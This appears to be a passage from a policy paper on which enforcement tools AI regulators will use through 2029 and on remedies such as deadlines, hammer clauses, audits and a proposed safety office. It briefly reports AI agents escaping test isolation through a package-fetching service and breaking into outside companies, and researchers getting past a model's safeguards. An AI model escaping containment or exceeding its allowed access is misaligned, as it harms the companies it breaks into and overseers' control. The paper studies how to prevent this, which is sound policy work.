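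Some AI models are easier to fix after release than any car, and others are impossible to fix. Developers run most of their strongest models on their own servers, so they can change or withdraw a model for every user at once, whereas many recalled cars are never repaired. When the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company said within a day that it would disable them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). But a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded. For such models, the regulator has to act before the release or punish the company after it.

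A few firms develop the most capable models, just as a few firms make most cars, whereas the CPSC deals with far more companies. A regulator could negotiate with each leading developer separately, so a rule's main advantage, binding every firm at once, matters less. Large developers can also afford long lawsuits, which raises c and D for any tool that would cost them substantial revenue.

Developers also hold most of the evidence. NHTSA can buy a car and crash it, and drug companies pay for their own trials because they can't sell without approval. An AI developer runs its most important tests inside the company, often before release, and usually needs nobody's approval. It has little reason to hand over data that would justify a strict rule, so such a rule would be harder to prepare and easier to overturn. Reporting duties are therefore especially valuable to a regulator, since most of its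 other tools depend on the information they provide.

Private lawsuits give firms a reason to settle with a regulator before it makes an official finding, as in the CPSC's Fast Track program. AI developers would have the same reason if many users sued them, but it is too early to say how much money they stand to lose.

New models appear faster than regulators can finish a case. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, and by late June the US government was asking the company to slow the release of GPT-5.6. A rule about how one generation of models must perform could be out of date before it took effect, which lowers B. A rule about conduct, such as how to isolate a model during hacking tests, would probably last longer.

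Regulators of cars, drugs and household goods may be the wrong comparison for an AI regulator. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored federal agencies on five measures that seemed relevant to AI. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scored almost twice as high as the Federal Reserve, which came second. The top scorers included the FDA but neither NHTSA nor the CPSC. This challenges the prediction that an AI regulator will drift toward the least contested tool, because the EPA kept writing rules despite its losses in court.

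But three of the five measures count words in an agency's published regulations, such as terms for restrictions or risk assessments. An agency that had drifted away from rules would tend to score low, so the search is biased toward agencies that never drifted. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offered the scores only as a way to find case studies. The EPA is still good evidence that drift is not inevitable, but it has powers over whole industries that most AI regulators lack.

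### The forecast

The forecast runs to the end of 2029 and covers bodies with safety or consumer protection powers over AI developers, mainly the EU AI Office, state attorneys general, New York's new office and the FTC. It ranks their tools by expected frequency of use, so a tool near the bottom could still matter more than one near the top.

Late-reporting cases will probably be the most common enforcement cases. New York's and California's reporting deadlines let a regulator prove a violation by comparing two dates, and the EU can fine companies that answer its information requests incompletely. NHTSA penalized Cruise for a similar failure.

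There may be too few reportable incidents for regulators to rely on failure-to-report cases. California's law, for example, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Companies can also avoid these cases by reporting everything. California's first big suit against OpenAI is mostly about misleading statements and unsafe testing, so attorneys general may be more willing to bring cases over substance than the model implies.

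Regulators will probably use **codes and guidance** more than any other tool to set expectations. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo) explains that an agency can issue guidance far more easily than a rule. The agency can also revise guidance when a new model makes it obsolete. The leading developers deal with the AI Office repeatedly and want its goodwill, much as drug companies want the FDA's.

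However, Meta refused to sign the EU code and faced no immediate penalty. Guidance can also lose its protection from lawsuits. Mashaw and Harfst predicted that NHTSA might next run into trouble in court over its habit of calling its policies nonbinding while threatening to enforce them through recalls. An AI regulator that treats a voluntary code as law would risk the same challenge.

When the law is uncertain, regulators and companies both have a reason to settle. The European Commission's questions about the break-ins are the first enforcement test of its AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the companies made binding promises about future tests, the Commission would not have to rule on whether those rules cover testing, and the companies would avoid a fine and a precedent.

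The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act is the best evidence against this prediction, because the Commission fined companies as often as it accepted their commitments. A developer might also prefer to fight if it thought one victory would permanently free its tests from European oversight.

**Rollbacks.** In a rollback, a developer withdraws a model, returns users to an older version or switches off a dangerous feature. This needs no new rule, and the company can usually do it in a day. Most rollbacks will probably be voluntary and follow a private conversation with the regulator, so the public may not learn that the regulator asked. Regulators might use rollbacks less than this ranking suggests because withdrawing a popular model hurts many customers, and the developer could say that its competitors' models have the same weakness. A rollback also doesn't help once the model's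 weights are public.

**Rules that copy existing safety frameworks.** Rules based on frameworks that developers have already written would meet little resistance, as NHTSA found with stability control. They rank low mainly because few regulators can write them, though New York's office can. In California such a rule would add little, because the state already requires companies to follow their own frameworks. These rules could move up quickly if lawmakers gave more regulators deadlines and a lighter rulemaking procedure, as Congress did for the CPSC in 2008.

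To formally block a release, a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before anyone has been hurt, mostly with the developer's own evidence. The developer will probably sue at once, because it loses money every day the release is delayed. The state safety laws also don't give US regulators the power to block releases. The chance that any of these bodies formally blocks a release by the end of 2029 is perhaps one in ten, though a national security agency has already done something close to it.

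### National security orders

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the step unprecedented. Anthropic had just released the models, and it turned them off for everyone.

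Anthropic explained the order by saying that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, 2026), while a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic then gradually brought back Fable 5 and could offer Mythos 5 to American organizations.

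This kind of order scores very well in the model. It took almost no preparation, because Commerce didn't need public comment, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no review by other agencies was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The law lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a license, and officials had often done so with companies selling chips to China, according to Just Security. Since the government did not publish the order at first, outsiders had little to challenge. Anthropic could have sued, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the company waited.

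The order might not have survived a lawsuit, but a high chance of losing matters little to an agency if the company is unlikely to sue. An essay on the Harvard Law Review website points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted access for foreigners everywhere. Commerce also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic could have argued that export rules exempt software that a company has already distributed widely.

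Later in June the administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). By October the administration had an unpublished framework for advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described this as a de facto licensing system and noted that nobody outside could tell which models it covered.

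These cases are the strongest evidence against ranking blocked releases last. The ranking may still hold for the safety regulators, but a developer or foreign customer who loses access will care little which agency was responsible. The cases also show that a tool few people can contest can be powerful, though such tools are usually weak. Drift toward the least contested tool could therefore lead the government to secret orders against single companies, which are both powerful and hard to challenge. Such orders can protect the public quickly, but they set no general standard, and the government can use them to punish a company it dislikes.

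### A catastrophe

A disaster could overturn the ranking. In the model, public anger turns the political loss into a gain, and a gain of just over 15 would rank the ambitious rule above the recall even if the agency still expected to lose most of its cases. The elixir deaths of 1937 and the thalidomide births led Congress to require review of drugs before sale. But after the Firestone tire failures and the Chinese toy recalls, Congress mainly strengthened recalls, reporting duties and standards. A repair could make a tire or toy safe for its next user, but a recall could not cure a poisoned patient. An irreversible AI disaster, such as an attack using a model whose weights were public, would probably push lawmakers toward controlling models before release.

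The 2026 break-ins were alarming but did modest damage. They led to voluntary commitments, information requests and one state lawsuit, as the forecast would predict for such an event.

### What would confirm or refute it

| Tool | Expected by December 2029 | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Late-reporting cases | More cases about late, missing or incomplete information than about whether a model was safe | Most cases challenge the quality of a developer's tests or safeguards |
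| Codes and guidance | The AI Office updates its code or guidance more often than it issues formal decisions | Leading developers leave the code, or a court treats guidance as an illegal rule |
| Settlements | More cases end in binding commitments than in contested fines or judgments | Most cases end in contested fines or judgments |
| Rollbacks | At least two developers withdraw or limit a hosted model after a safety regulator raises a concern, without a formal order | Regulators obtain no rollbacks, or usually need formal orders to get them |
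| Copied rules | New York writes rules about the contents of frameworks that most developers already meet | A regulator sets a performance standard that most developers fail when it is issued |
| Blocked releases | No safety regulator formally stops a release | A safety regulator stops one and wins in court |

The European Commission may soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be an early test of this forecast. Binding commitments would fit the forecast, and a fine for poor risk assessment during testing would count against it.

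These results could confirm the ranking without showing drift, because several of the laws put reports and codes first. The clearest sign of drift would be the Commission holding more talks, and issuing no order, after a developer refused to reduce a serious risk. In New York, it would be regulators making no rule after repeated incidents of the same kind.

Other observations could show which term in the model matters most. If judges uphold the first big decisions and regulators still avoid ambitious action, the risk of political backlash or a lack of staff explains this better than the courts do. If regulators become more cautious after an early defeat, with no change in their budgets or political support, the courts explain more of the caution. New York and the EU make a useful comparison because they regulate many of the same companies under different courts and politicians.

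## Ways to keep an AI regulator using its stronger tools

A rule about a young technology may be wrong, and a bad rule is hard to remove. Some scholars would therefore accept much of the drift toward less contested tools. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argued that regulators of fast-changing industries can do better with threats than with rules or formal cases. By threats he means warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials tell firms what they will act against. Without threats, he thinks, an agency must either make lasting law from poorly understood facts or ignore an industry at a critical stage. He finds threats much harder to justify in a settled industry.

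One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), listed four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and settled for $15,000 without having written a rule.

Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, similarly argue that an AI regulator who waits keeps the option of writing a better rule later, and that agencies could meanwhile apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety. Their center takes money from companies on both sides of such disputes. As a precedent, they cite a 2004 law in which Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until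 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches and protected people on the ground, and operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing.

Unlike space passengers, the companies whose systems AI agents broke into in 2026 had not accepted the risk. Congress has also extended the pause on spaceflight passenger safety rules to 2028, which suggests that temporary limits on regulation are hard to end.

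*Law Proofing the Future* (a 2026 article) proposes leaving new technology to judges, who would decide one case at a time. That would avoid premature rules, but judges learn about a danger only after somebody sues. Waiting helps only if the regulator learns something in the meantime, and AI developers hold most of the evidence.

Threats are also easy to abuse, because an official can use them to punish an opponent as easily as to protect the public. Brito's *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) notes that in 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to 78 retailers selling clothes labeled as bamboo. Brito found no sign that the agency had evidence against them, only a concern that the cloth might be rayon. He thinks Wu offers a false choice, because an agency can gather facts through public inquiries and workshops without threatening anyone. The International Center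 for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) criticized the Trump administration's FTC for sending warning letters to Apple and credit-card networks, which it described as government pressure over speech.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, argues that an agency may start with threats but should soon replace them with binding law. His main example is the FDA's handling of computerized medical devices. The agency prepared its first general policy on medical software in 1989 but later dropped it as impractical, according to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*. Cortez found that the FDA's informal approach became outdated during a computer revolution. He thinks an agency that starts with a weak position seldom changes it until a tragedy forces it to.

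Cortez contrasts the FDA with the FCC, which turned its early threats into binding rules. The D.C. Circuit struck down most of those rules in 2014, so his comparison is better evidence that waiting is harmful than that rules succeed. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* explains why waiting can become permanent. Agencies put off rules until they have enough evidence, and by then the industry is powerful enough to resist. Its example is NHTSA and self-driving cars. In the model of an agency's choice, a rule becomes easier to prepare as evidence accumulates but politically harder to adopt as the industry grows, so it may never look worthwhile. The case for waiting is much stronger if the agency must decide by a fixed date.

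### What each remedy changes

In the model, a tool is worth B(1 − c·l) − K − c·D − P to an agency, and doing nothing is worth zero. Some remedies raise the value of strong tools, while others lower the value of doing nothing or relying on weak tools.

| Remedy | Term it changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline or mandate | Doing nothing is worth less | A missed date invites lawsuits and hostile hearings |
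| Hammer clause | c falls, and doing nothing is worth less | Firms need the rule to escape a stricter default |
| Premarket approval | K falls and B rises | The firm gathers the evidence and loses sales while it argues |
| Narrower or later court review | l and D fall | The agency has less to defend, or defends it with more experience |
| Fee funding | K is easier to pay | Firms pay for the staff |
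| Independent audits | K and l fall | Outsiders collect evidence inside the company |
| Suits over delay | Doing nothing is worth less | A judge can order the agency to act |
| Expiry dates on guidance | K rises for guidance | The agency must renew or replace it |
| Duty to follow repeated cases with a rule | Another settlement is worth less | Settling no longer postpones the work of a rule |
| Yearly publication of tools used | P rises for weak tools | Legislators can see which tools the agency avoids |

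### Deadlines and standards written by lawmakers

About 8 percent of federal rules have a deadline from Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines speed up agencies only modestly. The Congressional Research Service puts the average gain at about 100 days, compared with the 511 days a typical rule takes. Agencies met their deadlines in only 27 percent of the cases studied. The Environmental Protection Agency was late on 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required. Some required rules never appear, according to *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019).

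Hurrying a rule can also weaken it in court. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* found that rules finished faster appear more likely to lose if challenged. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* found that deadlines weaken agencies' economic analysis, which judges often examine. A deadline can therefore make an agency act but also raise the risk that its rule loses in court. Mashaw and Harfst fault Congress for ordering rules from NHTSA without protecting those rules in court. The CPSC's deadlines for infant products worked better because Congress also gave it a lighter procedure and industry standards to copy.

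Lawmakers can remove the need for an agency rule by writing the standard into the statute. In 1984 Congress required companies that kept hazardous waste in open ponds to fit double liners and leak controls within four years. More than 90 percent of the ponds closed, according to *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill 1991). That was quick and effective, but few legislators could write an equally detailed standard for AI, and it would become outdated. A duty to report an escaped model within three days is simple enough to put in a statute, and New York's 72-hour deadline is already close to it.

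### Hammer clauses

A hammer clause sets a deadline and a strict default, usually a ban or a tougher rule, that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. The best-known example is the same 1984 law, which Congress passed because it no longer trusted EPA to regulate hazardous waste. In 1976 Congress had given the agency 18 months to write the first waste rules. EPA missed the deadline, citizens sued, and the agency issued the main rules in stages between 1980 and 1982.

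In 1984 Congress told EPA to set treatment standards for each kind of hazardous waste that companies buried or otherwise put on land. The deadlines ran from November 1986 to May 1990. If EPA missed the deadline for a waste, companies could no longer dispose of that waste on land, even after treating it. Hill, an EPA lawyer, reports that the agency issued every standard on time.

For wastes that EPA added to its list later, Congress gave the agency six months to set a standard but attached no ban. EPA missed those deadlines. An environmental group sued, and EPA agreed to a schedule in a settlement, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. It was still issuing the overdue standards in the 1990s. EPA also missed a March 1985 legal deadline for rules on underground tanks, and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit blamed interference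 from the president's budget office, according to *Environmental Law Reporter* (1986).

Under the same law, EPA met the deadlines that had a hammer (an automatic ban on disposal if the agency missed the date) and missed those that did not. The comparison isn't perfect, because six months was much less time than EPA had for the earlier wastes, and by 1985 the agency was already struggling with the number of deadlines, according to *Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources* (1985). But the result makes sense, because a missed date would have left manufacturers with waste they could not legally dispose of. Industry therefore needed the rule, and a White House that delayed it would have been held responsible for the ban.

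Congress used a milder hammer provision for food labels in 1990. If the FDA did not issue final rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become final. The agency substantially met the deadline, which was unusual for it. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Elizabeth Magill's study of the case found that the FDA neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions.

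A hammer is a default rule that takes effect if the regulator misses its deadline. For AI, that default should be one that developers dislike but can survive. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems worked somewhat like a hammer, because they were due to apply in August 2026 whether or not the technical standards were ready. When the standards came late, lawmakers postponed the date. The 1984 US hazardous waste law let EPA delay a ban by up to two years if the country did not have enough capacity to treat a waste, but the EU's original timetable had no similar provision. An AI hammer should cover a narrow activity and allow a short extension on stated grounds, so that legislators are less tempted to cancel it.

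### Approval before release

Premarket approval lasted at the FDA largely because delay hurts the applicant. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls premarket approval potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate. The institute is a research group critical of large technology companies, and it takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It argues that FDA-style approval would work best for particular uses of AI, where a test can show whether the product is safe and works. For general models, it thinks regulators may be unable to list every harm in advance.

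The institute also values approval because it produces information. Drug companies learned a great deal about how their products work because they needed evidence to sell them. AI developers already test their models extensively, but they choose the tests and decide what to publish. An approval rule would let the regulator make some of those choices.

There are serious objections to licensing AI. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call it a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". A licensing system could also protect leading firms from new rivals. In a Senate hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an agency that would license the most capable models, and Microsoft has lobbied for licensing too. The AI Now Institute warns that the market is hard to define, since companies like Walmart also develop AI. Developers might argue that their choices about what a model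 may say are protected speech.

An AI approval law would need an application deadline for models already on sale. After 1976, existing hazardous waste sites could keep operating while EPA considered their permits. The temporary requirements were lighter than the permanent ones, so the sites had little reason to finish their applications. In 1984 Congress gave land disposal sites one year to file the rest of their applications or lose permission to operate. Without a similar deadline, AI developers would benefit from delay on their older models, as makers of older devices benefited from the FDA's exceptions.

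If new models appear too quickly for a regulator to review each one, it could approve developers' testing processes instead. Cortez, in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes the FDA's plans to try something similar by focusing on firms rather than products. Reviewing firms would require fewer staff, but a good process can still produce a dangerous model. Approving individual models makes most sense when a developer plans to publish the weights, because no regulator can recall them. It would also be highly contested, since it would restrict releases that many researchers and small companies want.

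### Narrower or later court review

Lawmakers can limit how much an agency has to prove. For its infant-product rules, the CPSC did not have to make the kind of detailed findings that a court judged inadequate when it struck down the agency's magnet rule. An AI statute could limit judges to the general "arbitrary and capricious" standard. The AI Now Institute suggests that lawmakers also give the agency express power to interpret unclear terms, though a court could still hold that lawmakers had delegated too much power.

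Letting companies challenge a rule only after breaking it is harder to justify. Judges would have evidence of how the rule worked in practice, which NHTSA lacked when it defended its early standards. But a developer might spend years and large sums complying with a rule that turned out to be invalid. The Chrysler judges reviewed the passive restraint standard early partly for that reason.

A better reform would change what happens when an agency loses. The Chrysler ruling hurt NHTSA mostly by ordering a delay. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit was gentler with EPA's waste standards. It upheld the agency's decision to base them on the best available technology but told it to explain the decision more fully, and EPA published the explanation in February 1990.

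Suppose a rule stays in force while the agency corrects a mistake, so that losing in court removes only half of the rule's benefit. The ambitious rule in the earlier example, which usually fails in court, would then be worth 35 instead of 8, more than the recall's 23.4. But firms would have to obey a rule that a court had found faulty. That is reasonable when the fault is a missing explanation, but not when the agency had no power to write the rule, as a judge found with the FDA's rule on laboratory tests.

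### Fees and audits

An agency that charges fees has less reason to choose a tool because it is cheap. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. But the institute thinks this arrangement weakens the agency, because the FDA negotiates the terms with industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it spent their money and whether it met its deadlines.

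An AI law could avoid those negotiations by fixing the fee in the statute, for example as a share of a developer's revenue. A handful of companies would still provide most of the money and could threaten to move their work elsewhere. Legislators could also cut the agency's ordinary budget by the same amount. Fees could still matter more than any change in court review if understaffing causes most of the drift, as it may have at the CPSC.

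Independent audits would give a regulator the evidence it needs for a rule. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so nobody yet knows how well they work for AI. Altman also proposed audits to the Senate, with experts judging whether a model met stated safety thresholds. Illinois has set no such thresholds, so its auditors will face the same problem as those under the White House accord.

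Auditors also want the companies they audit to hire them again. A regulator could reduce that problem by assigning the auditor, receiving the report directly and requiring auditors to disclose serious incidents. An auditor with access to OpenAI's test logs might have found the company's undisclosed incidents before California sent a subpoena. Developers would lose some secrecy, and their test records may contain valuable technical details and instructions for attacks.

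### Suits to make an agency act

People who think an agency is doing too little can sue, but they usually lose unless the legislature has clearly ordered it to act. In federal court, they must point to a specific action that the law requires. The Congressional Research Service describes a case about overfishing that failed because the statute said the government "may" make a plan. Another suit challenged a review of offshore drilling procedures that had taken more than six years. It failed because the law required the agency only to review the procedures, not to finish the review.

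If the law requires a rule but sets no date, judges consider how long the agency has delayed, how much harm the delay causes, and what other work the agency has. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit accepted a five-year delay by the FCC over telephone charges. Judges are stricter when a delay affects health. In 1992 the same court gave the federal workplace safety agency a few months to finish a rule on cadmium, a toxic metal, after a delay of almost six years.

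A statutory deadline helps a great deal, because some courts hold that they must order an agency to act once it has missed one. But in 1991 the D.C. Circuit refused to order the FDA to speed up a generic drug application, although the agency had repeatedly missed its 180-day deadline. The judges reasoned that the order would only move one company ahead of others in the queue.

A plaintiff who wins a suit over agency delay still cannot choose the content of the rule. A judge can do little more than set deadlines. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a court that set new dates for EPA after the agency was six years late. An AI law could make these suits easier to win by ordering the regulator to write particular rules by particular dates. It would also need to let outsiders sue, which California's SB 53 does not.

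### Expiry dates, repeated incidents and public counts

Cortez argues that threats should be temporary, and guidance could likewise have an expiry date. After two years, for example, an agency would have to turn it into a rule, renew it with reasons or let it lapse. Fruits and colleagues want expiry dates on AI rules instead. That would encourage drift, because an agency would have to keep renewing its rules while its guidance lasted indefinitely. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends planned updates as the normal approach to new technology. Rules and guidance could both have review dates, but only guidance would expire automatically. An agency short of staff might, however, let useful guidance lapse without replacing it.

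An agency could also be required to write a rule after repeated cases. The FCC eventually wrote one without such a requirement. After the Madison River settlement, it issued a nonbinding policy statement on internet access and tried to enforce it against Comcast in 2008. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2010 that the agency lacked jurisdiction, and the FCC then wrote a rule. A court might have struck down an earlier rule too, but companies and the public would have learned sooner what powers the agency had.

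An agency's duty to consider a new rule should depend on the number of incidents, since the agency could avoid a threshold based on cases by bringing fewer of them. After three similar incidents in two years, it might have six months to propose a rule or explain publicly why none is needed. The 2026 break-ins would have met that threshold. Courts defer heavily to an agency's refusal to write a rule, so enforcing the duty would depend mostly on political pressure.

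The easiest remedy is for an agency to publish a yearly list of the tools it has used. Álvarez Ugarte (2026) argues in *Ruling by bullying* that more openness about routine contacts between regulators and companies would reduce the abuse of threats without making regulators less effective. The European Commission already publishes a log of its actions under the Digital Services Act. An AI regulator's list should include private requests to delay or withdraw a model, but leave out security details until the developer has fixed the flaw. It should group actions by hazard, because a single total can mislead, as the CPSC's total did.

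### A design for an AI safety office

Suppose Congress, or a large state, wanted to prevent another escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It could create an office with one urgent task and protect that task with several of these remedies:

- **The rule.** Within 18 months, the office must issue a rule on how developers isolate models during hacking tests and how quickly they stop and report an escape.
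- **The hammer.** If the office is late, developers may run those tests only on machines with no direct or indirect link to outside networks. The office may extend the deadline once, by six months, if it publishes its reasons.
- **The floor.** The rule must at least require developers to block outside connections by default, record every exception and have someone able to stop a test at any hour.
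- **The courts.** A company has 60 days to challenge the rule. If the judges find a fault that the office can correct, the rule stays in force for up to a year while it does so. If they strike the rule down, the default applies.
- **The money and evidence.** A fee set in the statute pays for the staff. The office assigns an auditor to each developer and receives the reports directly.
- **The follow-up.** Guidance expires after two years, three similar incidents trigger a proposed rule or a public explanation, and the office publishes its yearly list of actions.

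OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that fetched software packages, and the default would have forbidden that service. Developers would dislike the default because some tests are less realistic without such a service, so they would have a reason to help finish a rule that let them use one safely. They would also have less reason to sue over that rule, because winning could bring back the stricter default.

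Suppose a rule covers a single danger and so has a benefit of 60, compared with 100 for the ambitious rule. Without the protections, suppose also that firms sue 90 percent of the time and the office loses 60 percent of the cases. With K and D at 20 each, the rule is worth −10.4, so the office would rather do nothing. If the protections cut the chance of a lawsuit and the chance of losing it to 30 percent each, the rule is worth 28.6, slightly more than the recall. An office short of staff might still prefer several settlements, which is why the fee matters.

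The design leaves out general approval of new models because that would need far more reviewers, and a political fight over it could defeat the narrower rule. Lawmakers could later add approval for models whose weights a developer plans to publish.

### How the design could fail

An office under a deadline might write a trivial rule that requires only what the leading developers already do, as NHTSA did with automakers in its proposal on power windows. The floor in the law is meant to prevent this, but companies would lobby over its wording before the law passed. The governors of California and New York both cut back stronger AI bills. Even a good floor could end up requiring only precautions against an escape that has already happened.

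Developers could also capture the process without breaking any law. The office would need people who understand how to contain capable models, and most of them work for the companies it regulates. With 18 months to finish, it might adopt an industry draft with few changes. Assigned auditors would help only if they earned most of their income elsewhere, because otherwise they might go easy on developers in the hope of future consulting work.

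A court could reject the law itself. A state version would be vulnerable to a claim that it interferes with interstate commerce, and the Justice Department has a task force to sue states over AI laws. A federal version would be safer if Congress explicitly authorized testing, because the office would not have to defend its reading of an old statute. Developers might still object that audits compel speech or force them to reveal trade secrets, so the law should state that the ban on outside connections survives if a court strikes down the audit or reporting provisions.

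A hostile president could dismiss the head of the office, delay the rule at the budget office or tell officials not to enforce it. The hammer works against delay, because the stricter default takes effect if the rule is held up, but it does not help if officials refuse to enforce the default. States' power to enforce consumer product law was once uncertain too, and in 2008 Congress expressly let state attorneys general seek court orders, as the Congressional Research Service explains. An AI law could let them seek court orders to enforce the default.

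Legislators could still cancel the hammer provision. Developers would have 18 months to warn that the default would stop important safety research, and some of those warnings would be true. European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties after companies campaigned in a similar way.
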